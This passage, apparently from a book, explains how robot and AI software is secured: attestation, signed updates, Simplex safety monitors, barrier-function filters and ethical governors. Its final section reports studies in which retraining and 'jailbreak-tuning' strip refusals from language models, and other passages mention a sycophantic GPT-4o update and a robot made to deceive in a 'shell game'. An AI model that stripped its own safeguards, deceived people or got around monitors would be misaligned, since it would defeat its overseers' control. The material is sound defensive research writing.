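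*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a framework by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues that the internet standards body IETF published in 2023, describes the most important information the verifier needs in advance. The chip's manufacturer has to vouch that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip, and the software's developer has to supply the approved hashes. If the developer releases version 42 without sending its hash, the verifier may reject every robot that installs the update.

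The verifier also needs to know which chip is in which robot. Otherwise, an intruder who has altered one robot could connect another of the same model, with a genuine chip and approved software, to respond in place of the altered one.

Robots often contain several computers, and approved software on the main controller doesn't show that the joints are running approved firmware. Birkholz and colleagues describe large network routers in which each part produces its own report and a lead part sends all the reports to the verifier. In a robot arm, the main controller could collect reports from the joints and the safety processors, but a joint too simple to produce a report would remain unverified.

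### Dividing the power to sign

If one private key can authorise any update, a thief who copies it can install anything on every robot. The Update Framework, a public specification for software updates, reduces this danger by dividing the signing among four roles:

| Role | What it signs | What this helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys accepted for every role | Continued use of a stolen key |
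| Targets | The hash and length of each update | Installation of altered software |
| Snapshot | The version numbers of all current Targets files | Mixing files from different releases |
| Timestamp | The hash and version of the latest Snapshot file | Passing off old files as current |

An automated server has to renew the Timestamp file often, so the key that signs the file stays online, where it is easier to steal. The framework gives that key little power and advises developers to keep the more powerful keys offline. Each role can have several keys and require signatures from a minimum number of them, called the threshold.

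The framework also prevents an intruder from installing an old version of the robot's software that has a valid signature but a known security flaw. The robot records the version numbers it has accepted and rejects lower ones. An intruder who controls the network can still prevent updates, for example by resending the same old files, but the files expire, and the robot eventually reports a problem.

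This protection would also block a legitimate rollback, like the one that returned Airbus jets to earlier software. A developer who needs to restore old code can sign it again as a new release with a higher version number.

Uptane adapts these roles to vehicles and adds a second source of approval. An Image repository, controlled mainly by people, holds the approved software and its signed metadata. A Director repository, run mostly by automated programs, decides which images each vehicle should install. A computer that performs full verification accepts an image only if both repositories' metadata agree. An intruder who takes over the Director cannot approve new software, but might withhold updates or choose an unsuitable combination of genuine ones.

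Uptane lets a less powerful computer, perhaps one that controls a door lock, check only the Director's signature and rely on the vehicle's main computer for the full check. An intruder who controlled both the Director and the main computer could install any software on the less powerful computer.

### One stolen key out of three

Suppose three engineers hold Targets keys A, B and C, one each, and the robots require two signatures on every update. A thief copies key A and signs a malicious update with it. The robots find one valid signature and reject the update. Signing twice with A doesn't help, because each key counts only once. The company can still release updates signed with B and C.

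When the company discovers the theft, the Root role signs a new list of keys that replaces A with a new key, D. Each robot downloads the list the next time it checks for updates and then ignores A. If the thief steals B a month later, they again have only one useful key. But a robot that has been switched off since before the theft still accepts both A and B, so it is vulnerable until it gets the new list.

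If each key has a 1% chance of being stolen in a year and the thefts are independent, the chance that a thief gets at least two is

3(0.01)² − 2(0.01)³ ≈ 0.0003

or 0.03%, compared with 1% for a company that uses a single key. This is the formula for majority voting among three computers, and common causes weaken it in the same way. If all three keys are on one office computer, a single break-in exposes them all. Requiring all three signatures would make theft harder still, but then losing one key would block every update, including urgent repairs, until the company replaced it.

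The Root keys need the most care. The company can replace one stolen Root key by signing a new list of trusted keys with enough of the old Root keys and enough of the new ones. But a thief who steals enough Root keys to meet the threshold can sign a false list. The Update Framework calls safe recovery from this "nearly impossible" and advises the company to assume that attackers have already taken over machines.

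### A master key marked "DO NOT TRUST"

Many manufacturers of PCs and servers failed to replace a test key that their supplier meant only for use during development. The key was a Platform Key, the master key on which secure boot depends on these machines. Anyone with its private half can change which other keys a machine accepts, and so make it run malicious software at start-up. The supplier, American Megatrends (AMI), sells start-up firmware to computer makers and had included the words "DO NOT TRUST" in the name of one of its test keys.

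*PKfail*, the original disclosure by the security company Binarly, reports that device makers often left such keys in their products, so different makers' machines shared the same master key. The CERT Coordination Center's *Insecure Platform Key (PK) used in UEFI system firmware signature* (2024) explains that nothing in the firmware checked for the warning in the name. In December 2022, someone working for several device makers published the private half of one key in a public code repository. Binarly announced the problem in July 2024. Schneier on Security's *Compromising the Secure Boot Process* (2024) reports that it affected more than 200 models from Acer, Dell, Gigabyte, Intel and Supermicro.

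Supermicro corrected its firmware. Intel replied that it no longer supported the affected products. Microsoft and its partners released a tool for replacing the test keys, and Binarly set up a free website for checking firmware. In *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management*, Matrosov and Pagani (2025) of Binarly report that the share of affected devices fell sharply after the announcement. By May 2025 they had found none among that year's new devices. Affected machines already in use remain vulnerable until somebody replaces their keys.

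Measured boot could have revealed the problem earlier, because the firmware documented by TianoCore includes the Platform Key in its measurements. A verifier with a list of known test keys could have rejected any machine that used one. But the CERT Coordination Center notes that many machines cannot report such measurements to a remote computer.

A leaked key is much harder to replace if it is tied to the hardware. In 2023, a criminal group published data stolen from the computer maker MSI, including four private keys for Boot Guard, an Intel system that checks firmware. The leak affected 116 MSI devices. Boot Guard relies on a hash fused into the hardware. Matrosov and Pagani still found leaked keys of this kind in firmware released in 2025. Robot makers who burn their keys into fuses prevent intruders from changing them, but also lose the ability to replace a key after a theft.

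### Properly signed mistakes

Signature checks would not have stopped Universal Robots' faulty emergency-stop release, and they cannot stop sabotage before signing. Uptane explicitly does not cover malware inside a trusted package or attacks on the computers that build the software. If an intruder adds a hidden command to the source code of version 42 before the engineer signs it, every robot will accept that version.

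Signed software can also weaken the checks on other software. Matrosov and Pagani found a start-up program with a valid Microsoft signature and a flaw that let an intruder bypass secure boot. Because many computers accept programs signed with that Microsoft key, an intruder could copy the flawed program onto machines that had never used it and run it there.

The usual remedy is a list of forbidden hashes, but every machine has to receive the list. Matrosov and Pagani found that one official copy lacked entries that Microsoft's copy contained. Manufacturers who used the incomplete copy left their machines vulnerable to a publicly known attack for more than six months.

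### Changes after start-up

Attestation based on measured boot describes the software a robot loaded. If an intruder later exploits a flaw in a running program, the register keeps its old value. The Universal Robots flaw that let intruders run commands through the Dashboard Server could have been used this way. A fresh random number wouldn't expose the intruder, because it proves only that the chip signed the report recently, and the measurements could be weeks old.

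Restarting the robot removes changes that exist only in its working memory, and secure boot then blocks altered programs on its disk. Restarting doesn't fix the flaw that let an intruder in, so the intruder may be able to return. The robot could also measure its software again while running. Hashing a 14-gigabyte neural network at 2 gigabytes per second would take 7 seconds, which might be acceptable every hour but not before every movement.

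Some parts of a robot should change while it works. If a robot stores notes about earlier jobs and uses them to plan the next one, nobody can publish an approved hash of those notes in advance. A hash can show that the notes have changed, but not whether the change is harmful.

### When the verifier cannot be reached

A robot in a basement may lose its network connection for hours, so its owner has to decide whether it may keep working without a recent attestation. Winfield and Vanderelst faced the same choice with their ethics authentication server. If each approval lasts an hour, an intruder who takes over a robot just after an approval can keep it working for almost an hour. A network failure longer than an hour will stop every healthy robot it disconnects.

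Birkholz and colleagues describe a framework in which a device is unapproved until the verifier approves it. They also describe a hardware watchdog that restarts a device if fresh approvals stop arriving, so that malware cannot block repairs indefinitely. But a robot carrying someone down stairs shouldn't restart halfway. It would first need to put the person down and reach a safe state, using software that may be compromised. An attacker who can jam the network could also use such a watchdog to stop a whole fleet.

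A missing update server is less urgent. The robot can keep its current software and try again later, though any known flaws remain.

### Records that reveal later editing

After an accident, investigators need to know what software the robot had and what it did. Someone with access to the robot may want to change its records. A hash chain makes this detectable by applying the measured-boot formula to log entries:

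new chain value = H(old chain value ‖ new entry)

If someone edits entry 50 in a log of 1,000, every chain value from the 50th onwards changes. That person could recalculate all 951 values and leave a consistent log, so a copy of the latest value must be kept where they cannot change it. If a robot sends its latest chain value to an insurer every minute, an intruder can rewrite at most the last minute or so of entries without creating a mismatch with the insurer's copy.

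In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), Winfield and Jirotka proposed that every robot carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) adds that the recorder in a robot with ethical rules should log the internal states of the robot's ethical reasoning. In the shell game, such a record would have included the assistant's predictions, its score for each action and the button it had been told was correct. An investigator could then have distinguished a robot with a reversed scoring rule from one with a false input.

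Prototypes followed for two small robots, the e-puck and the MIRO, according to Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022). *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) sets out the draft standard. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect the robot's behaviour. The recorder can store sensor readings, camera images, decisions and the reasons for them, and it has separate fields for the position commanded from a motor and the position reached. Investigators can then look for a mechanical fault if the command was right but the movement was wrong, or examine the software or its inputs if the command was wrong.

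The draft does not make later editing detectable. It gives each record a checksum, a short number calculated from the record's contents with a non-cryptographic hash. The checksum would usually reveal accidental damage, but someone who edits a record can calculate a new checksum to match. A hash chain with a protected final value would make such edits detectable.

The draft has other limitations as a source of evidence. The robot's version number is optional, as are nearly all the fields describing its operation, including its decisions. No standard field holds a hash of the software, although a manufacturer could define one. When the recorder is full, new records replace the oldest. If a robot goes back to work after an accident, a recorder that stores 10,000 records and writes one per second will overwrite the evidence within three hours.

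Even a log that nobody can edit may contain entries that were false when recorded. A robot logs a faulty sensor's readings as it receives them, and an intruder who controls the robot can make it record movements that never happened. Investigators therefore need other evidence to check the log against. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a staged accident involving a volunteer wearing a powered upper-body frame. Other volunteers investigated it by interviewing the wearer and witnesses and comparing their accounts with the black box data. The exercise tried out a procedure for using interviews and logged data together, but nobody tried to falsify the log.

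### Attestation for robots and AI models

Researchers have begun to apply attestation to fleets of robots. *Practical Zero-Trust for Mission-Critical Robotic Fleets* (2026) combines TPM measurements at start-up with monitoring of network traffic and packet timing. It tests these defences against attacks on an active fleet that uses ROS 2, a common system for passing messages between a robot's programs.

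*Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) examines a weakness in the security features of ROS 2. These features can confirm which program sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that its contents match the robot's physical state. For example, a drifting force sensor's wrong readings would arrive in correctly authenticated messages.

For AI models, most proposals use a trusted execution environment, a region of a processor that the hardware isolates even from the operating system. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes such environments as an alternative that requires less computation than zero-knowledge proofs, which mathematically prove a fact about a calculation without revealing its private data. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), the environment hashes a model's weights once at start-up, then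 signs reports that link each output to the weights, the input and the standing instructions. If those instructions included a robot's safety rules, such a report could reveal that someone had removed a rule, but it couldn't show that the model had obeyed the remaining ones.

Companies that rent models through the cloud may be unable to get such reports. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that Google and Amazon sell protected computing environments, but neither offers attested answers through its main service for renting AI models. A robot maker using those services has to trust the provider's account of which model is directing its robots.

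Attested answers would still require some trust. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that the evidence is only as strong as the environment's design, the list of approved values and the hardware vendor's attestation system. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) adds that attestation does not protect against a provider that controls the whole system, which could produce false reports itself.

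*Attestable Audits* (2025) goes further and links a model's identity to evidence about its behaviour. A trusted environment runs a safety benchmark on the model and signs the score together with the model's hash. A customer can then check that the model they are using is the one that was tested. However, the audit environment could run only smaller models, so the method first makes a compressed copy and publishes proof of which model it came from. The score therefore applies to the copy, and compression may have changed the behaviour being tested.

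The signature makes such a score hard to forge, but the score is only as informative as the benchmark. Hashes, signatures and attestation can establish which software a robot loaded and whose key approved it, but they add nothing to what its developers already knew about its behaviour. Waymo's August 2025 release could have passed all these checks before it was installed on the cars that drove past stopped school buses.

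## Keeping safety limits outside the software that changes

Engineers can limit the harm that faulty software does, even when it has a valid signature, by putting some constraints in a separate, simpler system. A company can then replace the main software without changing those constraints. This works best for limits on speed, force and distance, which a simple device can measure.

### The Simplex architecture

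Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed one such design, called Simplex, because factory operators were afraid to update their software. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) includes an anecdote about a plant that never adopted a better production process, even though it required only a small change to the control program. The technician who wrote the program had left, and the last attempt to modify it had shut down production.

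Majority voting among three computers doesn't solve this problem. If the factory installs a new version on one of them, the other two outvote it and the improvement has no effect. If the factory installs it on two and the new version has a bug, the system follows the faulty commands. Sha and colleagues call this the upgrade paradox.

In Simplex, a complex controller proposes a command, and a safety monitor predicts where that command would take the machine. If a simple backup controller could still keep the machine safe from there, the machine carries out the command. Otherwise the backup takes over. The monitor doesn't have to establish that a command is correct. Sha points out in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* that this is often impossible, and that checking whether the machine can still recover is much easier.

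The Carnegie Mellon team demonstrated the design on a rod that falls over unless a computer keeps balancing it. They invited audience members to put bugs into the control program while it ran. The team reported that these changes could improve the balancing but not degrade it, though they did not say how many bugs people tried.

The Boeing 777 similarly has two flight controllers. The normal one runs complex software that was new when the aircraft was designed. The second uses rules from the Boeing 747, which engineers understood well after more than 25 years of use. According to Sha, the normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the second one can handle.

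The backup may be a single manoeuvre. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, a system that keeps aircraft from flying into the ground. Its backup rolls the aircraft and pulls it up.

Designers usually verify the backup in advance, but *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that checks during operation can replace this step. The monitor checks each new plan before accepting it, and if a plan fails, the machine continues with the last one that passed. The backup can therefore be an unverified neural network. In one of the paper's case studies, groups of F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks avoided collisions even though the networks occasionally issued unsafe commands.

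Designers also have to decide what happens after the backup takes over. In the traditional design, it keeps control permanently, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019). This is safe, but a delivery robot might then stand in a corridor until someone resets it. The paper's version can return control to the neural network and retrain it to avoid the commands that caused the switch. Retraining means the network also changes after deployment, but the monitor still checks its commands.

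The monitor can work without slowing the robot down. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) tested mobile robots in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*. The decision to switch took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the time between commands. The robots stayed safe when the researchers injected faults.

### Safety controllers and physical limits

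Factory robots commonly have a separate safety controller, which reads devices such as door switches and light curtains and can cut power to the motors. ISO 13849-1, a standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, grades safety functions from performance level a, the lowest, to e. Level d means fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, level c fewer than three, and level b fewer than ten. A thousand robots working around the clock at level d could therefore have up to nine such failures a year.

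The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, sets default levels. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* lists these as level c for the emergency stop and level d for the protective stop, which a device such as a light curtain triggers automatically. Robots must also have a reduced-speed function, at level d, that limits them to 250 millimetres per second or less. A designer may choose a different level after a more thorough risk assessment.

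These failure rates exclude software mistakes, such as the error that interfered with Universal Robots' emergency stop. ISO 13849-1 addresses those through rules for specifying, reviewing and testing the software. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from Germany's accident insurers, lists what designers must specify for each safety function, including what triggers it, how quickly it must work, what happens if the power fails and when the machine may restart. Designers must also minimise people's reasons for bypassing a safety function, such as a light curtain that stops the robot every few minutes unnecessarily.

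Some limits do not depend on software. A steel block bolted beside a joint keeps the joint from turning past it, whatever the controller commands. An electrical switch at the same point could cut the motor's power. A limit stored as a number in software, however, could change with the next update. ISO 10218 covers all three kinds of limit, according to iTeh Standards' *Robotics — Safety requirements*.

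The 2025 edition also creates a class of robots that are too weak to be a significant hazard. The moving parts of a Class I robot may weigh no more than 10 kilograms, move no faster than 250 millimetres per second and press with no more than 50 newtons (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025, *New standards for industrial robots*). The arm must be physically unable to exceed these limits, so a stronger arm that software restricts to the same values does not qualify. An intruder who replaced all the software on a Class I robot still could not make it exceed them.

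Because of these physical limits, a Class I robot's safety functions need only reach level b. But Ferraro and colleagues warn that a dangerous tool may require a higher level. If a protective stop depends on a level b function in the robot and a level c function in the tool, the whole stop generally reaches only level b. The company that assembles the system may then have to improve the robot's function or add an independent one.

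### Safe sets and control barriers

Moving robots need limits that depend on their surroundings, and a monitor needs an exact definition of them. Engineers write the robot's state, such as its position and speed, as x. They then choose a function h that is positive when the robot is safe, zero at the boundary and negative when it is unsafe. The safe set contains every state for which

h(x) ≥ 0

A robot that starts in this set will stay in it if its movements always satisfy the control barrier condition:

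dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive constant. The condition allows h to fall, but more slowly as it gets closer to zero. Suppose a robot must keep a certain margin from an obstacle, h is its distance beyond that margin, and α is 1 per second. With 1.5 metres to spare, the robot may approach at up to 1.5 metres per second. With 10 centimetres to spare, it may approach at up to 10 centimetres per second. Even if the robot always moves as fast as the condition permits, h shrinks as h(0)e^(−αt), which never reaches zero.

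A safety filter checks every command against this condition. It leaves the command unchanged if the condition holds, and otherwise calculates the smallest correction that satisfies the condition. A filter can therefore steer a robot around an obstacle without handing control to a backup. Jäger and colleagues note that filters can make a machine chatter, or switch rapidly between commands. A Simplex monitor may intervene unnecessarily if its designers know only roughly where the backup can recover.

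The condition guarantees nothing if the robot cannot satisfy it. If α were 4 per second in the example above, the robot could approach at 6 metres per second with 1.5 metres to spare, but it would then have to brake at 24 metres per second squared, more than twice the acceleration of gravity. The function h must therefore include the robot's stopping distance.

### A robot with worn brakes

Suppose a wheeled robot is moving towards a person who is standing still. The robot takes 0.2 seconds to react and must stop at least 0.5 metres away. If d is the distance to the person, v the speed and b the deceleration from braking, then

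h = d − 0.5 − 0.2v − v²/(2b)

With the person 2 metres away and brakes that give 2 metres per second squared, h ≥ 0 means that

0.2v + v²/4 ≤ 1.5

The highest permitted speed is about 2.08 metres per second. At that speed, the robot travels 0.42 metres while it reacts and 1.08 metres while it brakes, which leaves the half-metre margin.

The barrier condition gives the braking the robot needs at that moment. With these values, the rate of change of h is

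dh/dt = −v − (0.2 + v/2)(dv/dt)

Since h is now zero, it must not fall any further, so the robot has to slow down at a rate of at least 1.68 metres per second squared. Its brakes can do that when they are in good condition.

If wear has halved the braking deceleration to 1 metre per second squared, the robot needs about 2.58 metres to stop from the same speed, and it hits the person at about 1.1 metres per second. The monitor's code is unchanged, and an attestation report would match the approved version, but the braking value in the code is no longer correct.

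The half-metre margin allows for some brake wear, since the robot would still stop short of the person as long as its brakes slowed it by at least 1.37 metres per second squared. A cautious designer could assume a deceleration of only 1 metre per second squared from the start, which would lower the permitted speed by about a quarter, to 1.54 metres per second. The monitor could also measure the deceleration each time the robot stops and lower the speed limit when the deceleration falls, though this would make the monitor more complicated.

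Even with good brakes, the formula fails if the person moves. The robot takes about 1.24 seconds to stop, and someone walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second would cover nearly 1.9 metres in that time.

### Safety filters on learned controllers

A filter can constrain a neural network without changing its weights. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal (2026) tested such a filter on a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The filter represented the gripper, wrist and forearm as five ellipsoids and a nearby object as another. It corrected commands that would have violated the barrier condition between the robot's ellipsoids and the object's.

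In simulation, the arm disturbed the object in 65.62% of trials without the filter and 27.27% with it. Even a push of about a millimetre counted as a disturbance. In trials with recorded contact between the robot and the object, the rate fell from 53.85% to 13.17%. The filter corrected about a quarter of all commands. The arm completed its task about as often with the filter (61.38% of trials) as without it (62.93%). It completed the task without disturbing the object in 50.43% of trials with the filter, up from 29.35% without it.

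A real arm was tested in 16 trials with the filter and 16 without. It touched the object 3 times with the filter and 11 times without it, and correctly placed the item it was carrying in 11 trials with the filter and 13 without. The samples are small, but the results suggest a similar benefit outside simulation.

A filter that reduces collisions to 27% falls far short of a guarantee. The mathematical guarantee holds only if the object stands still, the filter knows its exact position and shape, and a safe command is always available. When Agarwal replaced the camera estimates with exact information in one simulated condition, the collision rate fell only from 22.44% to 18.43%, so better cameras would not have prevented most of the remaining collisions. The filter also had no verified backup, so if it could find no safe command, the arm carried out the network's original one.

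Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, got much better safety results in a simpler setting, with a stationary obstacle in the path of a real arm. Without a filter the arm hit the obstacle in every run, and with one it never did. But the filter sometimes ruined the arm's performance, as these completion rates show:

| Model and task | No filter | Filter | Filter, after training on varied paths |
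|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, put a sponge in a basket | 30% | 5% | 65% |
| π0.5, close a drawer | 45% | 5% | 75% |
| GR00T N1.5, put a sponge in a basket | 35% | 40% | 75% |
| GR00T N1.5, close a drawer | 70% | 40% | 70% |

Each figure comes from 20 runs. The researchers attribute the losses to the filter pushing the arm into positions its training had not covered. For the last column, they trained the models on the same number of demonstrations, but many of these followed curved paths or passed to the left or right.

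The π0.5 model still needed the filter after the varied training. When the researchers removed the filter, only 80% of runs with familiar obstacles and 50% of runs with unfamiliar ones were free of collisions. A company that updates a robot's network can keep the same filter, but it should retest whether the robot can still do its job when the filter intervenes.

Other experiments show that a network and a filter can conflict. In *VLPSA* (2026), some failures happened because the network kept directing the robot to pick up an object that the filter prevented it from touching. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) reports that some arms jittered in front of an obstacle, and others avoided one obstacle but hit a second.

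### The ethical governor

The separate rule can also be an ethical one. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, by Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, describes an "ethical governor" for armed robots, placed between the main controller and the parts that carry out its commands. The governor blocks an attack if the laws of war or the rules of engagement prohibit it, or if no rule requires the robot to fire. Otherwise, it looks for a weapon and aim that limit harm to civilians, and permits the attack only if that harm is proportionate.

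In one simulation, a drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral, in an area where it has permission to attack. The main controller orders an attack, as it does for every enemy it identifies. The governor blocks the order because the cemetery counts as protected cultural property. The governor also reports the reason, so that the robot can plan again and the commander knows what happened.

This rule is as easy to compute as a speed limit because it checks only whether the drone has identified a target and whether the target is near a cultural landmark. Establishing those facts is much harder. If the drone's map omitted the cemetery, the prohibition would not apply. Arkin and colleagues assume that robots will be able to identify targets accurately, though they acknowledge that the technology of the time could not do this in most situations.

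The design also depends heavily on nobody removing the governor. To make their robot aggressive, Vanderelst and Winfield had to reverse its scoring rule. In Arkin's simulation, an intruder would only have to bypass the governor, because the main controller already orders every attack it can.

Arkin and colleagues added a variable called guilt, which rises if an attack does more damage than the robot predicted or if operators criticise the robot. As guilt rises, the robot loses the use of its weapons, starting with the most destructive. It cannot get them back until a review after the mission, although operators may be able to override the restriction if they accept responsibility. Designers have to choose how much guilt each kind of harm adds, and the researchers used arbitrary numbers. Their formula also adds less guilt for the same harm when the mission is more important. Someone could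 weaken the constraint by changing one of these settings without altering any rule.

### Harms without a simple safe set

A drone that holds its fire is in a clear safe state as far as its own weapons are concerned. A care robot that hands out medicine has no equivalent, because withholding a medicine can be as harmful as giving the wrong one. Two pills may look alike and require the same arm movement, but whether either is safe to give depends on who the patient is, what they have already taken and whether the label is right.

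A monitor can cover parts of such a problem. Sha's example is a pump that lets patients give themselves painkillers after surgery. The pump must stay safe however often the patient presses the button, and it can do this by limiting the dose. That limit would not reveal that someone had loaded the wrong drug. Scanning the drug's barcode and comparing it with the prescription would catch many such mistakes, but not an error in the prescription itself.

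Deception is even harder to define. In the shell game, the robot's arm moved in much the same way whether it pointed to the right or wrong button, and both movements would satisfy any limit on speed, force or distance. To block the harmful gesture, a monitor would have to determine which button was correct and predict how the human would interpret the gesture. That would require much of the main controller's knowledge and reasoning, so the monitor would be difficult to verify for the same reasons as the controller.

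Even a simple geometric monitor depends on its sensors, as Boeing's automatic function on the 737 MAX did. Giving the monitor its own sensor helps, unless a single problem, such as a dirty window in front of two cameras, disables both sensors.

An intruder may also be able to change the monitor's firmware, as on the MiR robots whose safety computer still had its default password. DGUV says ISO 13849-1 does not cover computer security and has no specific requirements for software that uses AI. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 does add security requirements where they affect a robot's safety, according to The Robot Report.

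### Whether anyone should be able to change the monitor

Manufacturers could prevent tampering with the monitor's software by storing it in memory that nobody can rewrite. The best argument for this is that a small program may never need rewriting, because engineers can check it thoroughly before sale. If a monitor's output depends only on the current values of 20 yes-or-no inputs, there are 1,048,576 possible combinations, and a computer can test them all in seconds. A neural network that reads a black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels has 2^10,000 possible inputs, which is far too many to test.

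If the monitor is unchanged, the evidence for its safety remains valid when the company updates the main software, as long as the robot's body and use stay the same. Sha and his collaborators planned to build the backup controller directly into a configurable chip, where faults in the operating system could not affect it.

A mistake in an unchangeable monitor can be fixed only by replacing hardware. If Universal Robots' emergency-stop error had been in unchangeable memory, the company would have had to replace a part in every affected robot instead of issuing new software. At three hours per robot, repairing 10,000 robots would take 30,000 hours, or about a year for 15 technicians. In the meantime, owners would have to stop using their robots or accept a known danger. Even a monitor that was correct at first can become wrong, for example when the brakes wear or the owner fits a heavier tool.

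Sha and colleagues wanted every part of Simplex to be replaceable, including the architecture itself. In their procedure, the new component first runs beside the old one and receives the same inputs, but its outputs have no effect. Once those outputs have settled, the system switches to the new component, and it can return to the old one if the switch fails. This trial run would reveal many mistakes in a new monitor, but it would probably miss one that appears only when a person steps in front of the robot, unless engineers staged that situation.

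A compromise is to lock the monitor's code but let authorised people change a few settings. ISO 13849-1 has rules for this, and the 2023 edition requires more detailed records of such changes. The manufacturer could also let robots accept a remote change only if it makes a limit stricter. In the braking example, the company could then lower the assumed deceleration for a whole fleet in minutes, but a technician would have to press a switch inside each robot to raise it again. An intruder could still make every robot extremely slow remotely. The switch would keep distant intruders from loosening the limits, but it would not stop an owner who wanted the robots to work faster.

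## Whether trained constraints survive retraining

A safety monitor can enforce a speed limit on a robot arm, but limits on speed or force cannot distinguish mixing two cleaning products for a household chore from mixing them to make a poisonous gas. Robot makers rely on neural networks trained to make such distinctions. Companies then train the same networks further to adapt them to a new building or job, and this can remove what the networks learned earlier.

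### How language models come to direct robots

A language model learns to continue text by adjusting its weights over an enormous number of examples. Engineers usually connect it to a robot in one of two ways. The first is to use the model as a planner. It receives an instruction such as "clear the table" and a list of what the robot can do, then writes steps for ordinary control software to carry out. The second is to build a vision-language-action model, which produces movements directly instead of writing a plan. Its developers start with a network already trained on pictures and text, then train it on recorded demonstrations that pair camera images and an instruction with the movements a human operator made. The π0.5 model that put a sponge in a basket works this way.

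A planner can refuse a request in words, but a vision-language-action model may not be able to, because its training demonstrations pair every instruction with a movement.

### How more training removes a refusal

Developers teach a model to refuse after it has learned to write. They train it on harmful requests paired with refusals, and then on ratings that reward it for refusing such requests and answering ordinary ones. Each training step moves the weights slightly:

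new weights = old weights − η × (slope of the loss)

The loss measures how far the model's answers are from the desired ones, the slope gives the direction to change each weight, and η sets how large the change is. When a company later trains the model on its own examples, the loss covers only those examples. If none of them is a harmful request, nothing in the calculation preserves the model's refusals.

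A simplified model shows how quickly retraining can weaken a trained constraint. Let z be a score that a network computes for a harmful request, and let the network refuse with probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)). At z = 4.6, it refuses 99% of the time. If later training happens to lower z by 4.6, it refuses half the time, and if z falls by 9.2 in total, it refuses 1% of the time.

Retraining can remove a constraint without deleting a rule, because the network never contained one. When Vanderelst and Winfield reversed their robot's scoring, an inspector could have found the changed line of code. A retrained network may differ from the original in billions of weights, and a hash would show only that it had changed. LoRA, a common retraining method, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, yet it removes refusals almost as well as retraining the whole network.

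Refusals also tend to be shallow. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier work by Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) rarely alters a model's underlying abilities and typically adds a thin "wrapper" over them. A model that refuses to explain something dangerous therefore usually still has the knowledge to do so.

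### Accidental loss and deliberate removal

Some companies accidentally lose a model's safeguards. A warehouse operator might do this by training a model on thousands of picking orders, all of which it should obey, so that the training always rewards obedience. A model's own developer can make the same kind of mistake, as OpenAI did when it released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic.

Other people remove the safeguards on purpose, by training a copy of the model to answer what it used to refuse. This takes some skill, but the AI safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI point out in the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) that one professional team can publish an altered model for ordinary users to download and run.

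### TamperBench

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TAMPERBENCH*, tested both accidental and deliberate changes on 21 language models with published weights. The models had between 0.6 and 8 billion weights, and five included special defences. Of the nine kinds of tampering tested, two were ordinary retraining on harmless data, and six trained the model on harmful material in different ways. The ninth disturbed the model's internal calculations while it ran, without changing the weights. Because the outcome depends on settings such as the step size, an automated search ran 40 trials for each of the 189 pairings of model and method, or 7,560 in all.

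From each search, the researchers kept the most harmful version of the model that had lost no more than 10% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. A model that began at 45%, for example, had to score at least 40.5%. Without this limit, they could have selected models that training had badly damaged. The most harmful version of Qwen3-8B scored 18% on the test, down from 59%, and its answers to dangerous questions would probably have been of little use to anyone.

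They measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, in which a second language model grades each answer to a harmful request:

score = (1 − r) × (s + c)/2

Here r is 1 if the model refused and 0 if it answered, while s and c are ratings from 0 to 1 of how specific and how convincing the answer was. A refusal scores 0, and a fully specific and convincing answer scores 1.

For each of the 21 models, at least one kind of tampering produced an average score above 0.74. Since no answer can score more than 1, each model answered at least 74% of the harmful requests. Among the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights, the worst-case average ranged from 0.86 to 0.90. The most damaging method, a form of "jailbreak-tuning", scored highest on 14 models and averaged 0.84. Straightforward harmful retraining was nearly as effective, averaging 0.82 when applied to the whole network and 0.81 with LoRA.

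Retraining on harmless data did much less damage than malicious tampering. For Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the averages were 0.35 and 0.85, respectively. The 0.35 comes from the worst settings the search found, so a company that retrained the model once with ordinary settings would probably see a smaller loss.

Hossain and colleagues ran only a few trials on larger models, but those models resisted tampering no better. Harmful retraining brought Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the version with 8 billion weights. More safety training before release had no consistent effect either. Qwen3 models with full post-training generally resisted tampering slightly better than their unfinished "base" versions, while in the Llama family the base versions generally did slightly better.

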